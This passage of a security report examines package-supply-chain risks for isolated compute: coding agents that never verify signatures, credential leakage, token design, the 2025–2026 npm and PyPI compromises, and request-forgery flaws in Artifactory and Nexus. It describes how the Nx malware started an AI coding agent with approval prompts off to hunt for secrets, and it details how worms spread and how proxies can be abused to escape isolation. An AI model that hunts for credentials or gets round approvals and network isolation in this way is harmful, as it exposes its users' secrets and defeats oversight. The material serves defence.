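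The researchers also wrote a program of about 400 lines that checks each `pip install` command before it runs. It caught ten of the eleven traps it was tested on, though they had designed it with those traps in mind. They did not give developers the same tests as the agents, so the study cannot show whether agents are more careless.

### Whether agents check a package's origin

Some publishers provide evidence of where their software came from, such as a signature or an attestation (a signed statement of who built a package, from which source and how). In *Do AI Coding Assistants Check Before They Install?*, Shan (2026) tested whether agents look at this evidence. She registered the full plan before the first trial, so she could not choose a favourable measure afterwards.

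Shan took six real research projects and made nine versions of each. One was unchanged, and others added a signature, an attestation, a list of components or a statement of the project's official channels. In some versions, the signature or attestation came from the wrong party. Shan then asked three models to install the software, in a total of 1,920 trials. Logs from the test machines recorded which files the agents opened and which commands they ran, so the results did not depend on what the agents claimed.

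In 9 trials (0.5%), the agent opened one of these files before installing or before the session ended. It never ran a command to verify one, so a fake signature worked as well as a real one. In another 194 trials with three more powerful models, the agent opened a file once and never verified one.

The 0.5% rate needs careful interpretation because 1,200 of the trials used one small model that typically finished in two steps and never opened the files. All nine positive trials came from Claude Sonnet 5, making up 2.5% of its 360 trials. The finding that none of the models did any verification is more reliable.

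The test conditions were also unusual in that the agents installed from a folder on a machine with no network, and most installation commands failed because the dependencies were unavailable. Nobody had asked the agents to verify anything. An agent fetching a package through a working proxy might behave differently, though nothing in the results suggests that it would check signatures unprompted.

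Asking for approval did not help either. In half of the trials, the harness requested permission before each command, and a script granted all 4,498 requests. Agents opened the files in 3 of those 960 trials, compared with 6 of the 960 without the approval step. Shan did not test what happens when a person reads the request and refuses.

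## How credentials leak through the package system

Code from a package normally runs with the same access as the user or job that started it. On many machines this includes access to tokens and keys. A malicious package can steal these, and the attacker can keep using them after the package is removed. Attackers can also use stolen tokens to publish more malicious packages. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a case that began when an attack through Trivy, a security scanner, exposed an API token. Malicious releases of two packages, litellm and telnyx, then appeared on PyPI and collected credentials from the machines that installed them.

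### Who holds which credential

| Credential | Holder | Rights | Usual lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token for reading from the proxy | An isolated machine or job | Download packages | Artifactory: one hour or one year, depending on how somebody creates it |
| The proxy's upstream token | The proxy | Download from a registry that requires a login | Depends on the upstream; npm's 90-day limit covers only tokens that can publish |
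| Publishing token | A developer | Release new versions of a package | npm: 7 days by default, 90 at most; PyPI: long-lived |
| Build-system secrets | The service that builds and tests software | Publish packages, read source code, use cloud accounts | Often until somebody replaces them |
| Administrator key | Administrators, and companion products such as Xray | Change settings, create users and tokens | Whatever an administrator chooses, including no expiry |

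The first row has two values because JFrog documents two default token lifetimes. JFrog's *Access Tokens* gives one hour, but the guide to its command-line tool gives the platform's default period, typically a year. An administrator should check the lifetime of the token the server issued.

npm set no limit on how long a publishing token could last until October 2025, when GitHub, which owns npm, announced the 90-day maximum in *Strengthening npm security* (2025). Two months later, GitHub revoked all of npm's older "classic" tokens, and a developer who logs in from the command line now gets a two-hour session, according to GitHub's *npm classic tokens revoked, session-based auth and CLI token management now available* (2025).

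Giving a token a short lifetime doesn't help much if it can be used to create another token. Some npm tokens work without the second login step, such as a code from a phone, so that automated systems can use them. Until July 2026, a thief with one of these could create new tokens or add a maintainer to a package to keep access after the original expired. GitHub ended this with the restrictions described in *Restricting npm bypass-2FA granular access tokens* (2026).

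Tokens can also grant more access than their labels suggest. *Package Manager CWEs* (Nesbitt, 2026) reviews about 200 security advisories for dependency managers and registries. In one case from 2020, a PyPI token meant only for uploads gave its holder the same access as a logged-in user if a program sent it in a certain way.

### How tokens get out

The simplest way for credentials to leak is through installed code. A job usually gets its secrets as files in the home directory or as environment variables, which are named values that any program the job starts can read. A harmful package can read either without exploiting a security flaw.

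On 26 August 2025, attackers published malicious versions of Nx, a JavaScript build tool with about four million downloads a week. Docker, which sells sandboxes for coding agents, says the install script looked for keys and tokens in the usual places. If the script found an AI coding agent on the machine, it started the agent with approval prompts turned off and had it search for more. The agent was already logged in and could read everything its user could. The Codecov attack of 2021 and the Shai-Hulud attacks on npm in 2025 also collected secrets from build systems.

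*The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026), a report by GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked secrets, analysed what the malware in the second Shai-Hulud attack took from 6,943 machines. Of these, 59% were build machines. The report found 33,185 different secrets, at least 3,760 of which still worked at the time of the analysis. Each working secret appeared in about eight places on the same machine, so deleting one copy would have left the others in place.

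GitGuardian's summary gives the share of machines holding more than ten secrets as 44%. The text of the full report gives about 30%, but the published counts support 44%. All the machines had installed a compromised npm package, so the figures may not apply to a laboratory's training cluster, but they show that build machines deserve as much attention as laptops.

On isolated compute, the firewall should stop stolen secrets from going straight to an outside server. But tokens are small enough to leak through the names of the packages a program requests. An intruder already inside the network can use a token on internal services without sending it anywhere else.

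A dependency manager can also give a token to the wrong server without any harmful package on the machine. Nesbitt found a client that sent its token with every request, to any server. Other clients followed redirects, which are replies telling the client to look at a different address, and sent the token there too. This mistake keeps recurring, and an August 2026 advisory in GCVE, a public database of security flaws, reports it in gitoxide, a program for fetching source code. gitoxide checked the address it first requested but not the one it was redirected to.

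A firewall limits this risk for an isolated machine by blocking access to most of the servers that might receive the token. The proxy can reach those servers, so the same mistake in the proxy's software could expose its upstream token.

Developers also publish secrets by accident. A package is an archive of a project folder, so it may include a settings file with a password in it. Tools usually let developers list files to leave out, but Nesbitt describes a case where the packing tool ignored the list. In *Leaving Authentication Credentials in Public Code*, Schneier reports that an earlier GitGuardian search of 450,000 PyPI projects found almost 4,000 different secrets in nearly 3,000 projects.

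Container images can also leak credentials. GitGuardian examined private image registries that their owners had mistakenly left open to the internet and found secrets in 18% of the images. About 15% of those secrets still worked. In a laboratory, the likely source of a leak is pip's configuration file, since its `index-url` line may contain the proxy token. If the build copies that file into an image, anyone who can download the image can read the token.

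The same line can put the token in a log, because a program that prints the address it is downloading from also prints any password in that address. Nesbitt lists an advisory for this problem. JFrog's command for creating tokens prints the whole token by default, so a build script that runs it may save the token in the build log. Usually, many more people can read build logs than can administer the proxy.

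### How many secrets are exposed

GitGuardian counted 28,649,024 new secrets in public GitHub commits (saved changes to code) in 2025, 34% more than in 2024. Of these, 1,275,105 belonged to AI services, up 81%.

The totals overstate the trend. Public commits grew by about 43% over the same year, faster than the secrets in them, so the average commit became slightly less likely to contain one. GitGuardian also added 105 detectors in 2025, many of them for AI services, which may explain part of the rise in leaked AI-service secrets.

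Commits written with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, leaked secrets at about twice the general rate over the year. In GitGuardian's report, the monthly rate peaked at 31 secrets per 1,000 commits in August and fell to 13 by December, about the same as for people working without the tool. Docker nonetheless quotes the doubling as a current fact about AI-assisted code.

GitGuardian retested leaked secrets that had worked in 2022 and found that 64% still worked in January 2026. It says this is because a key that several systems use is difficult to replace, as the change may break something. It also found at least one secret in 32.2% of the internal repositories it monitored, compared with 5.6% of public ones. An intruder or a model with access to a laboratory's internal code may therefore find working keys without attacking anything.

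### One token for 500 jobs

Suppose a laboratory runs 500 jobs that all need packages from Artifactory. The easy way is to give every job a copy of one token that is valid for 90 days. Ten days later, one job installs a malicious package that copies the token. Somebody elsewhere on the internal network then uses the token to download the laboratory's private packages.

The proxy's log records the token, but all 500 jobs use it, so investigators cannot tell from the log which job leaked it. The log may also contain the network address of the thief's machine, but that doesn't identify job 317 either. Investigators have to examine every job that ran in those ten days.

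They also cannot revoke the thief's copy alone. Revoking the token cuts off all 500 jobs, and any job partway through an installation may fail. Someone then has to distribute a new token. This makes it tempting to wait for a convenient moment, but if nobody acts, the stolen copy works for another 80 days.

Now suppose that each job gets its own token, valid for one hour. Artifactory lets an administrator issue a token to something other than a person, so each token can carry its job's number. The log shows that the suspicious downloads used job 317's token, so investigators can go straight to what that job installed.

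| | One 90-day token | 500 one-hour tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Can the log identify the job that lost the token? | No | Yes |
| Average time left after a theft at a random moment | 45 days | 30 minutes |
| Can an administrator revoke it early? | Yes, for all 500 jobs at once | Not under Artifactory's default settings |
| Jobs that lose access if the laboratory acts at once | 500 | None |

A stolen one-hour token has, on average, 2,160 times less time left than a stolen 90-day token. But by default, Artifactory cannot revoke tokens with a lifetime under six hours. An administrator can lower that threshold, though JFrog advises against setting it below two hours because the extra checks slow the server. In practice, a stolen one-hour token stays valid until it expires. Resetting the certificate that signs the tokens would cancel it immediately, along with every other token on the server.

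Tokens that last six hours or more can therefore be revoked individually, but a stolen one stays usable for longer if nobody notices the theft. A one-hour lifetime seems better for most jobs, since GitGuardian's figures suggest that people often fail to revoke leaked secrets even when they can.

An automated program can use a token within seconds of finding it, so a thirty-minute lifetime still leaves plenty of time. A short lifetime helps most when the thief finds the token later, in an old log or a published image. It helps less if the harmful code stays on the machine, because the code can copy each new token as it arrives.

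Long jobs need a way to renew their access tokens. Artifactory can issue a refresh token, which the holder exchanges for a new access token. By default, this exchange works for up to 24 hours after the old access token expires. If the job keeps both tokens in the same place, anyone who steals them can also renew access. It is safer for the scheduler, the program that starts the jobs, to hold the refresh token and pass only the short-lived access token to the job.

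Sharing a token is common because it is easy to set up. Many of OpenAI's research workloads used the same Artifactory credential until July 2026, when OpenAI removed it from new workloads.

### Giving each job less

A job that only installs packages should have a read-only token. An attacker who steals it may be able to download private packages but cannot use it to replace a package that other machines will install.

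When an ordinary user creates a token in Artifactory, it gets all of that user's permissions by default. JFrog's *Create Scoped Token* says that only administrators can choose any scope they like. If an engineer who can upload packages creates a token for a job, the job can therefore upload packages too. An administrator can prevent this by creating a read-only group and issuing the jobs' tokens for that group.

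npm has offered similar limits since 2022. GitHub's *Limit scope of npm tokens with the new granular access tokens* (2022) lets users restrict a token to reading, to particular packages or to a range of network addresses. The address limit is useful for a proxy's upstream token, because a copy then stops working outside the laboratory's own network.

Docker goes further and keeps the real credential out of the job. Code in its sandbox receives only a placeholder, and a separate program on the host machine adds the credential as each request leaves. The same arrangement could work in front of a package proxy. Harmful code inside the sandbox could still send requests with the job's permissions while it was running, but it would have no credential to copy.

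### Trusted publishing

Publishing tokens need the most protection because one stolen token can affect everyone who installs the package. With trusted publishing, a project no longer has to store a long-lived token. The registry accepts a signed statement of identity from the build system and issues a temporary token.

PyPI's *Internals and Technical Details* explains how a build process gets permission to upload a package. The project's owner tells PyPI which build process may publish the package, such as the one defined in `release.yml` in a particular GitHub repository. When that process runs, GitHub gives it a signed identity token naming the repository and the file. The process sends this token to PyPI, which checks GitHub's signature and compares the details with the owner's settings. If they match, PyPI issues an upload token that lasts 15 minutes.

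The upload token covers every project that has registered the same build process. PyPI also checks the GitHub account's permanent ID number, so an outsider cannot gain access by registering an abandoned account name. It has no such protection for GitLab, another code host, so someone who took over an old account name there would still pass the check.

This removes the token that would otherwise stay on a laptop or in a build system's settings for months. But it covers only publishing, so isolated jobs still need a way to read from the proxy. JFrog offers build systems a similar exchange for access to Artifactory.

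Trusted publishing does not stop an attacker who gets code into the build process. PyPI's *Security model and considerations* warns that weaknesses there "can be equivalent to credential compromise". An attacker did this to TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries, in May 2026. SLSA, a project that sets standards for software builds, reports in *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026) that the attacker's code took the identity token from the running release process and published 84 malicious packages. Their attestations were valid and named the right repository.

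Other gaps come from routine project administration. By default, anyone who can change a GitHub repository's code without approval can also change the conditions under which it publishes. Removing a maintainer from a PyPI project does not remove the build processes that person registered. A dishonest maintainer can publish malware through a registered build process as easily as with a stored token.

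PyPI recommends building a package in one job and uploading it in a second job that does nothing else. Only the second job can use the identity token. This keeps the token away from the project's dependencies, which run during the build, although a harmful dependency could still alter the files before the upload. A project can also require a person to approve each release.

GitHub is moving npm in the same direction. From January 2027, it plans to stop tokens that bypass two-factor authentication from publishing directly. These tokens could still be used to prepare a release, but a maintainer would have to approve it with a second factor. An attacker with a stolen token would then need a maintainer to approve the malicious release, though the maintainer might do so without inspecting the package.

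## Supply-chain compromises from 2018 to 2026

According to PyPI, most malware on the registry arrives in newly created packages, often under misspelt names. But the best-known attacks since 2018 mostly used real projects, so victims requested the right package and received a malicious release.

A package proxy with no lockfile, screening or release delay passes on whatever the registry lists, including compromised releases, although its stored index page may be too old to list a release that is quickly removed. How much damage the code then does on an isolated machine depends mainly on the firewall and on the credentials it can reach.

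### From event-stream to Ultralytics

In 2018 an attacker added code for stealing cryptocurrency to event-stream, an npm package with 1.5 million downloads a week. McCann describes the theft as targeted, so the download figure is a poor guide to the number of victims. A proxy would have relayed the package to everyone who requested it, including people the attacker was not targeting.

McCann also cites the 2024 backdoor in XZ Utils, a compression program that many Linux systems include. The releases were signed, but the signatures gave no protection because the attacker had deceived the person who held the signing key. A proxy that checked signatures would have let the backdoor through. Linux systems usually get such programs from their distribution's own package service, so a laboratory that monitors only its Python and JavaScript packages would have missed the backdoor.

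The dependency confusion attack on PyTorch's test releases in December 2022 used the package name `torchtriton`. A proxy that merged PyTorch's own index with PyPI could also have selected the malicious package from PyPI, as pip did.

In *Preflight*, Jandali, Sheybani and colleagues (2026) tested several compromised packages in a sandbox but left out `torchtriton` because they could not identify the exact malicious file. Registries delete harmful files to protect users, but this also removes evidence. A proxy's permanent copy complicates cleanup, but it may be the best record an investigator has.

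The researchers did obtain version 8.3.41 of Ultralytics, the compromised release from December 2024. Ultralytics is a Python package for computer vision, and its best-known models are called YOLO. They ran the same test program with the compromised version and with the clean one before it, 8.3.40. When the program created a YOLO model, the compromised version contacted a new address and started a separate download program. Importing the package alone triggered nothing suspicious.

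A laboratory that tested new packages by installing and importing them would therefore have approved this one. The harmful code would first have run when a real job loaded a model, probably on a machine with training data and a powerful processor. A proxy would have relayed the release, but a firewall that blocked outgoing connections would have stopped the code from reaching its server.

### How the npm worm spreads

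The Shai-Hulud npm worm of September 2025 stole secrets from build systems, as the Codecov attackers had in 2021, but it also used them to spread. Shan writes that the worm spread through maintainer accounts and automation. On 23 September, CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, issued an alert about a widespread npm compromise.

Mishcon de Reya's *Shai-Hulud Burrows Into The Software Supply Chain* (2026), a law firm's note on a later wave, describes how the worm gets from one package to the next:

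1. A developer's computer or a build machine installs an infected release, and the install script runs.
2. The script collects tokens from the machine, including any that can publish to npm.
3. It uses a publishing token to list the other packages that the same account controls.
4. It publishes a new version of those packages with the worm inside.
5. People who use those packages install the new versions, and the process starts again.

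Suppose each infected release reaches two machines with a usable publishing token before npm removes it, and each token can publish three packages. One infected release then leads to six more, those lead to 36, and those lead to 216. If npm removed releases fast enough that only one in four reached such a machine, each release would lead to an average of 0.75 new ones, and the worm would die out. Quick removal, fewer tokens on build machines and tokens that cover fewer packages all lower the average number of new infected releases each one leads to. GitHub announced npm's 90-day token limit the month after CISA's alert.

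The attacks continued after the limit. A second Shai-Hulud wave stole the secrets that GitGuardian analysed. *Supply chain attack on TanStack* (2026), from the German technology site heise, reports the security company Socket's finding that a campaign its operators call "Mini Shai-Hulud" has been active since 29 April 2026. The campaign attacked npm packages related to SAP, the business software company, and then TanStack. Heise's *After cyberattacks* (2026) reports that it had also reached AntV, a group of packages from China's Ant Group.

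On 8 October 2026, researchers found the worm in the npm package of Tensorlake, a company that runs AI agents and their code in isolated environments. The package had about 12,000 downloads a week, and detection took about 11 minutes. Mishcon de Reya points out that Tensorlake's isolation did not protect its customers, because developers install the package on their own computers and build machines before anything runs inside Tensorlake's sandbox.

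Under some circumstances, this version of the malware could also wipe the victim's home directory if somebody revoked a stolen GitHub token, which is the usual response to a theft. It is therefore safer to disconnect an infected machine before revoking its tokens, even though the delay gives the thief more time to use them.

On isolated compute, a proxy would relay the infected release and the install script would run. The worm should then stop spreading, since a job that only installs packages has no npm publishing token and the firewall blocks direct connections to npm. But if the job has a token that can upload to the laboratory's own package server, a worm that used the addresses and tokens in the machine's settings could spread to every job that installs internal packages.

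### LiteLLM in March 2026

LiteLLM is a gateway library, so it often runs in environments that hold API keys for many AI providers. On 24 March 2026 an attacker published versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 on PyPI.

InfoQ's *PyPI Supply Chain Attack Compromises LiteLLM, Enabling the Exfiltration of Sensitive Information* (2026) credits Callum McMahon, a researcher at FutureSearch, with discovering the compromise. Trend Micro's *Your AI Stack Just Handed Over Your Root Keys* explains that a bug made the malware keep starting copies of itself until the machine stopped working. Without that bug, the theft might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

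Published accounts differ on how long the releases were available. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says about 40 minutes. PyPI says 2 hours and 32 minutes, including 1 hour and 19 minutes before anyone reported a problem. PyPI's figure is more credible because PyPI operates the server and breaks the time into stages. PyPI also counted over 119,000 downloads, while InfoQ reported over 40,000.

PyPI used its count to estimate how many people install LiteLLM without pinning a version. At the usual rate of about 1,700 installations a minute, there would have been about 258,000 in that time. The malicious releases accounted for 119,000, or 46%. The estimate assumes that traffic was normal that morning. It is also based on downloads rather than machines, so a build may be counted each time it runs, and a proxy that serves five hundred machines may be counted only once.

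Many of those downloads may not have led to a theft. PyPI writes that the malware ran on installation, but LiteLLM's description is more specific. In version 1.82.7, the harmful code was in the file for running LiteLLM as a gateway server. Version 1.82.8 kept that code and added a `.pth` file, which Python reads whenever it starts. When Jandali and colleagues tested 1.82.7, a program that used LiteLLM only to call a model showed no suspicious behaviour, but one that ran the gateway tried to reach two addresses from which cloud machines can obtain information about themselves, including credentials.

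In August the security company Hudson Rock analysed a 153 GB archive of data stolen in the attack and linked it to 2,488 corporate domains, including those of AWS, Samsung, Cisco and Salesforce. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) reports this and a similar estimate from a second firm, CloudSEK. The presence of a company's domain in the archive suggests that some of its data or logins leaked, but doesn't prove that anyone broke into its systems.

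PyPI attributes the attack to a publishing token exposed through Trivy, the security scanner, and LiteLLM believes the same. That explanation is less certain than it first seemed, because BoostSecurity's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* found the clean version of Trivy in the build logs of every run it sampled between 19 and 24 March. The sample may have missed the relevant run, or the token may have leaked another way. LiteLLM's evidence shows that the attacker uploaded the files directly to PyPI, bypassing the project's release process.

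The same group was running a longer campaign, which Datadog Security Labs traces from Trivy through npm, the internal code of Trivy's maker, and the security company Checkmarx to PyPI. Three days after LiteLLM, the group compromised telnyx, a package for telephone services. This time trusted reporters triggered PyPI's automatic quarantine, but it still depended on people noticing the compromise, and the package remained available for 3 hours and 42 minutes, over an hour longer than LiteLLM.

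A busy Artifactory proxy with the default two-hour cache period would have relayed the compromised LiteLLM releases, because it would have refreshed its index page at least once during the 2 hours and 32 minutes they were available. Users of LiteLLM's official Docker image were not affected because the image pinned its dependency versions. Afterwards, LiteLLM and telnyx switched to trusted publishing, and LiteLLM rebuilt its release process with isolated environments and extra checks.

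### TanStack and the AI companies in May 2026

GitLab's *CVE-2026-45321* (2026) describes how an attacker combined three weaknesses to compromise TanStack without a stolen password or long-lived token. An automated process ran code from an outsider's proposed change. That code planted altered files in a cache that the release process also used. When the release process ran, the planted code took the process's identity token from memory and published to npm as TanStack.

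vLLM's rule about which machines may write to its shared store guards against planted files of this kind. TanStack had allowed material to pass from an unapproved change to a trusted build.

By GitLab's times, the 84 malicious versions, spread over 42 packages, were published within about six minutes. A release stays dangerous until npm removes it or installers stop choosing it, but Runtime Verification's *What the TanStack npm compromise tells us about software trust* (2026) treats those six minutes as the time in which an installation was dangerous. Across the wider wave that included TanStack, SafeDep's *Mass Supply Chain Attack Hits TanStack, Mistral AI npm and PyPI Packages* (2026) counted 404 malicious versions of more than 170 npm packages and two PyPI packages.

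One of the PyPI packages belonged to the French AI company Mistral. Mistral (2026) found that the worm had affected a developer's device and then published infected versions of Mistral's packages on both registries, without affecting the company's own infrastructure. According to the times in GitLab's *GHSA-jgg6-4rpr-wfh7* (2026), the npm versions appeared at 22:45 UTC on 11 May and were gone between two and three and a half hours later. They did no harm because they called a file that did not exist.

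The PyPI version, mistralai 2.4.6, did work. It ran when a program imported the package on Linux, and it stayed available for two to four hours. Mistral used trusted publishing for its normal releases, but this upload bypassed it. GitLab's *GHSA-wx9m-wx4f-4cmg* (2026) notes that the project has no source code or build run for version 2.4.6. Trusted publishing gives less protection if a project still accepts uploads by another method.

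An isolated Linux machine could have received the compromised package mistralai 2.4.6 through its proxy and run the first part of the malware, a downloader that fetched the credential-stealing program from an outside server. A firewall with a strict allowlist would have blocked that download and prevented the theft. Mistral tells users to check their private mirrors, caches and container images for the compromised versions too.

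OpenAI was among the companies that installed an infected TanStack package. Its *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) says the malware reached two employees' devices and then some of the internal source code those employees could read. The attackers took what the company calls limited credential material. The affected code repositories held the certificates that prove OpenAI's applications are genuine, so the company replaced them and asked Mac users to update their apps by 12 June. OpenAI investigated with an outside forensics firm and reports no evidence that anyone reached customer data or altered its software.

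After an earlier incident involving Axios, another JavaScript library, OpenAI had begun to set package managers to refuse very new releases. The two devices did not yet have this setting, which OpenAI says would have prevented the download. A proxy can apply such a rule to every machine that has to use it, without anyone having to update each device.

Grafana Labs, which makes system-monitoring software, took longer to recover. The attack reached it on 11 May, and the outside investigation started on 1 June. Its *Post incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* quotes the investigators as finding no evidence of tampering with the code the company delivers to users. A stolen token can cause harm weeks after the package is removed, and the review's title shows that this theft led to a ransom demand.

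LiteLLM avoided this wave because it contacts Mistral's service directly over the web and does not install Mistral's package, as LiteLLM's *Security Update* (May 2026) explains.

### LiteLLM again in October 2026

On 21 October 2026, LiteLLM published a malicious version 1.107.0 of its package. In March the attacker had bypassed the release process, but this time LiteLLM writes that the process "built, signed and published" the malicious version. Checking only that the signature was valid would not have caught it.

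The attacker controlled three engineers' GitHub accounts. According to Help Net Security, the attacker used one to change the release process and start it, a second to approve the release, and a third to delete the records. A rule that a second person must approve each release assumes that different people control the two accounts, but here the attacker controlled both.

The tokens for those accounts apparently came from the logs of LiteLLM's own gateway, which the company used internally and had left open to the internet. LiteLLM noted that Claude Code sometimes includes a user's GitHub token in its traffic, so a gateway that logs the full text can store the token. The attackers first got in without anyone having to install a harmful package, probably through a recently patched security flaw, though LiteLLM had not confirmed the flaw's role a day after the attack.

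The bad release stayed on PyPI for 1 hour and 44 minutes and in the container registries for 2 hours and 34 minutes. Several of the container tags it took over, such as `latest`, are used to get the newest version without naming it. The official container image, which had been safe in March, was one of the routes by which the October attack reached users. Customers who used LiteLLM's private registry received neither the bad package nor the bad image.

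The malware ran whenever Python started, even in programs that never used LiteLLM. It collected cloud credentials, browser logins and the login files of AI coding tools. Researchers at the security company Wiz saw the attacker start testing stolen AWS credentials about four and a half hours after the data left the victims' systems. A credential with a one-hour lifetime would have expired by then.

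The one visible clue was in the container image's build records, which named the source as `Berri-AI/litellm` instead of the real project, `BerriAI/litellm`. A check that compared the full name with the expected one would have caught the mismatch, but a person skimming the record could easily miss the hyphen. A plain proxy does not read such records and would have relayed the release if it had refreshed its index page in time.

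### Microsoft's Agent Framework in November 2026

The next attack used the official Python package of Microsoft's Agent Framework, a toolkit for building AI agents. On 17 November an attacker published version 1.26.1 with a `.pth` file that stole credentials. PyPI quarantined it after 31 minutes, but the attacker could still publish new releases. Two minutes later they published 1.26.2, which lasted about eight minutes, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft's official Agent Framework Python package on PyPI hijacked* (2026).

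TechRadar estimates about 150 downloads, based on an average of 287 an hour. That corresponds to the first 31 minutes, and including the second version brings the total to nearly 190. Both figures assume that every user downloaded the newest version. If about half had pinned an older one, as PyPI estimated for LiteLLM, the total would be below 100. Either way, the attack reached far fewer machines than the one in March.

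Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft’s official Python agent framework* (2026) reports that the malware read the environment variables of up to 300 other running programs. If a laboratory gives every job its own short-lived token but runs many jobs on one machine without separating them, one malicious package may be able to collect all the tokens.

It also requested new tokens from cloud services, because a cloud machine can often get one by proving its identity. The security company StepSecurity found the requests in the code but no confirmation that any succeeded. Replacing the passwords and keys on an infected machine does not cancel a token that a cloud service has already issued to it.

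The bad versions still used Microsoft's genuine core package, so programs built on the framework worked as usual and would have passed ordinary tests. The malware sent everything it found to a public website in one request. On an isolated machine with a strict allowlist, that request would have failed, though the code could still have used whatever it found on the internal network.

### What a proxy's cache changes

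A proxy can miss these short-lived releases because it refreshes its index only periodically. Suppose a busy Artifactory server refreshes its index page every two hours, and a bad release is available for 30 minutes at an unpredictable time. The chance that a refresh falls within those 30 minutes is 30 out of 120, or one in four. Otherwise, the release never appears in the index that the isolated machines use.

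But if the proxy does pick up the release, it keeps listing it for the next two hours. If the first installation cached the file, every unpinned installation in those two hours gets the bad version, even after the registry has removed it. A one-in-four chance of a two-hour exposure averages 30 minutes, the same as with no proxy.

The same holds for releases that last longer. A cache delays exposure and makes it less predictable, but doesn't reduce it on average. The delay could still help a laboratory if its staff read about an attack and block the affected version at the proxy before the next refresh, though in November they would have had only minutes to do so.

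The table below compares the 2026 cases with known times. The last column assumes a busy proxy with a two-hour cache and jobs that accept the newest version.

| Case | How the attacker could publish | When the harmful code ran | Time available | Known reach | Plain proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM, March | Stolen publishing token; source disputed | When the gateway ran; in 1.82.8 also when Python started | 2 h 32 min | 119,000 downloads; data linked to 2,488 domains | Relayed |
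| TanStack, May | Identity token taken from the release process | On installation | Published within 6 min; removal later | OpenAI and Grafana Labs among the victims | Relayed if refreshed before removal |
| mistralai on PyPI, May | Upload outside the normal release process, after infection of a developer's device | On import, on Linux | 2 to 4 h | Unknown | Relayed |
| Tensorlake, October | Unknown | On installation | At least 11 min | About 12,000 downloads in a normal week | At least 1 chance in 11 of relaying it |
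| LiteLLM, October | Three engineers' GitHub accounts | When Python started | 1 h 44 min on PyPI | Unknown; attacker used some stolen AWS credentials | 87% chance of relaying it |
| Agent Framework, November | Unknown; access survived the first quarantine | When Python started | 31 min, then 8 min | Probably fewer than 200 downloads | About 1 chance in 3 of relaying it |

A plain proxy could not have recognised the bad release in any of these cases, and would have avoided one only because of timing. The firewall would have been more useful, because the malware in March, October and November, and the downloader in Mistral's package, all needed to contact an outside server. The attackers were mostly after credentials, and an isolated machine would have had few to steal and no way to send them out.

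Attackers' ways of publishing malicious versions have also become harder to block with a single rule. LiteLLM adopted trusted publishing after March but still lost control of its release process in October. The infected TanStack versions were published through trusted publishing, while the Mistral attacker avoided it.

### Attacks that nobody has found

The table covers only attacks that somebody caught, and its times suggest that the Python and JavaScript communities catch these within hours, perhaps faster than they used to. All the cases involved well-known packages whose new releases several security companies examine, and the March attack was discovered because a bug in it crashed a computer.

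Quieter attacks last longer. The fake BoltDB module stayed in Google's Go service for more than three years. A PyPI campaign that began on 25 September 2026 was still available on 2 December, as Infosecurity Magazine's *DevGating PyPI Malware Hides Until it Reaches Developers* reports. It used four pairs of packages. The two packages in each pair came from different accounts and each held part of the harmful code, so neither looked complete on its own.

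The code was also encrypted, and the key was the name of another module that a real project would probably have loaded. In a sandbox that tested the package alone, the key was missing, so nothing happened. Each package had at most a few hundred downloads by mid-November, so this campaign was tiny compared with LiteLLM. The campaign's current payload was a harmless placeholder, but an earlier one had given the attacker remote control of the machine.

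A proxy would have relayed these packages at any point in those two months, regardless of its two-hour cache. Delaying new releases for a few days would have helped against the cases in the table, but not against these packages, which stayed available for longer than that.

Figures for how far the attacks spread are also incomplete. Hudson Rock's count of 2,488 domains came from an archive of stolen data, not from the affected companies. Without that archive, the best public measure of the March attack's reach would still be PyPI's download count, which does not show how many machines received the same file through a proxy.

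## Security flaws in the proxy software itself

In the attacks described so far, the proxy would have relayed the harmful package while working as intended. But the proxy software also has security flaws of its own. These matter more on isolated compute than elsewhere, because anyone who takes control of the proxy also gets its internet access.

### Why a package proxy is hard to secure

A proxy makes internet requests for users who are not allowed to make their own, so the isolation depends on users being unable to choose where those requests go. This is hard to enforce because the user has to name a package, the name becomes part of a web address, and the upstream server may redirect the request elsewhere.

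Each package format also has its own rules for names, addresses and index pages, so the proxy needs separate code for each one. Much of this code opens files written by strangers. The flaws that JFrog disclosed in the summer of 2026 involved at least eight formats, from Rust's Cargo to Puppet, a tool for configuring servers.

The same server stores upstream tokens and signing keys, and it usually has a web page for administrators. Its users include those administrators and jobs running code that nobody has read.

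Proxy software can also inherit flaws from its dependencies. JFrog's *Artifactory Fixed Security Vulnerabilities* lists flaws from software that Artifactory depends on, including the Tomcat web server and Node.js, which runs JavaScript on servers. Most entries are library flaws that JFrog had to check but says do not affect Artifactory, often because Artifactory never uses the faulty part.

Severity ratings can understate the risk that a proxy flaw poses to a laboratory. A flaw gets a lower score if the attacker needs an account, which makes sense for a company worried about outsiders. But an isolated job can reach the proxy by design and often already has a token for it.

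### What each kind of flaw costs

Server-side request forgery lets a user make a server send requests the user could not send directly. On isolated compute, the greater worry is that a job will use it to reach the internet through the proxy, whereas most companies worry about outsiders reaching their internal systems. If the proxy passes back the reply, the job has something close to a web connection. Even if it does not, the job may still be able to send data out.

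In July 2026 JFrog disclosed that Artifactory repositories for Terraform, a tool for setting up cloud systems, could contact arbitrary destinations and return the response. Anyone with read access to a remote Cargo repository could also make Artifactory fetch unintended addresses, so a read-only token would not have prevented this.

The forged request can also target an internal address, such as the metadata service that gives cloud machines their credentials. In January, Sonatype (2026) described a new Nexus setting that stops proxy repositories from contacting private networks, and said that Nexus always blocks the metadata address. But in July, Sonatype (2026) disclosed that Nexus did not apply its protections to redirects. A hostile upstream server could therefore make Nexus fetch cloud credentials and deliver them to a user as if they were a package.

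The private-network setting is off by default. Sonatype had planned to turn it on in version 3.90.0 but dropped the plan in February. It gave no reason, but it warns that the setting can break repositories that fetch packages from internal servers.

Other features that connect to an address a user supplies can have the same problem. The stack.watch page *Sonatype Nexus Repository Manager*, which collects published flaws, lists request forgery in the Nexus features for testing email, retrieving certificates and sending automatic notifications. Those three features require special permissions, so an ordinary job should not be able to use them.

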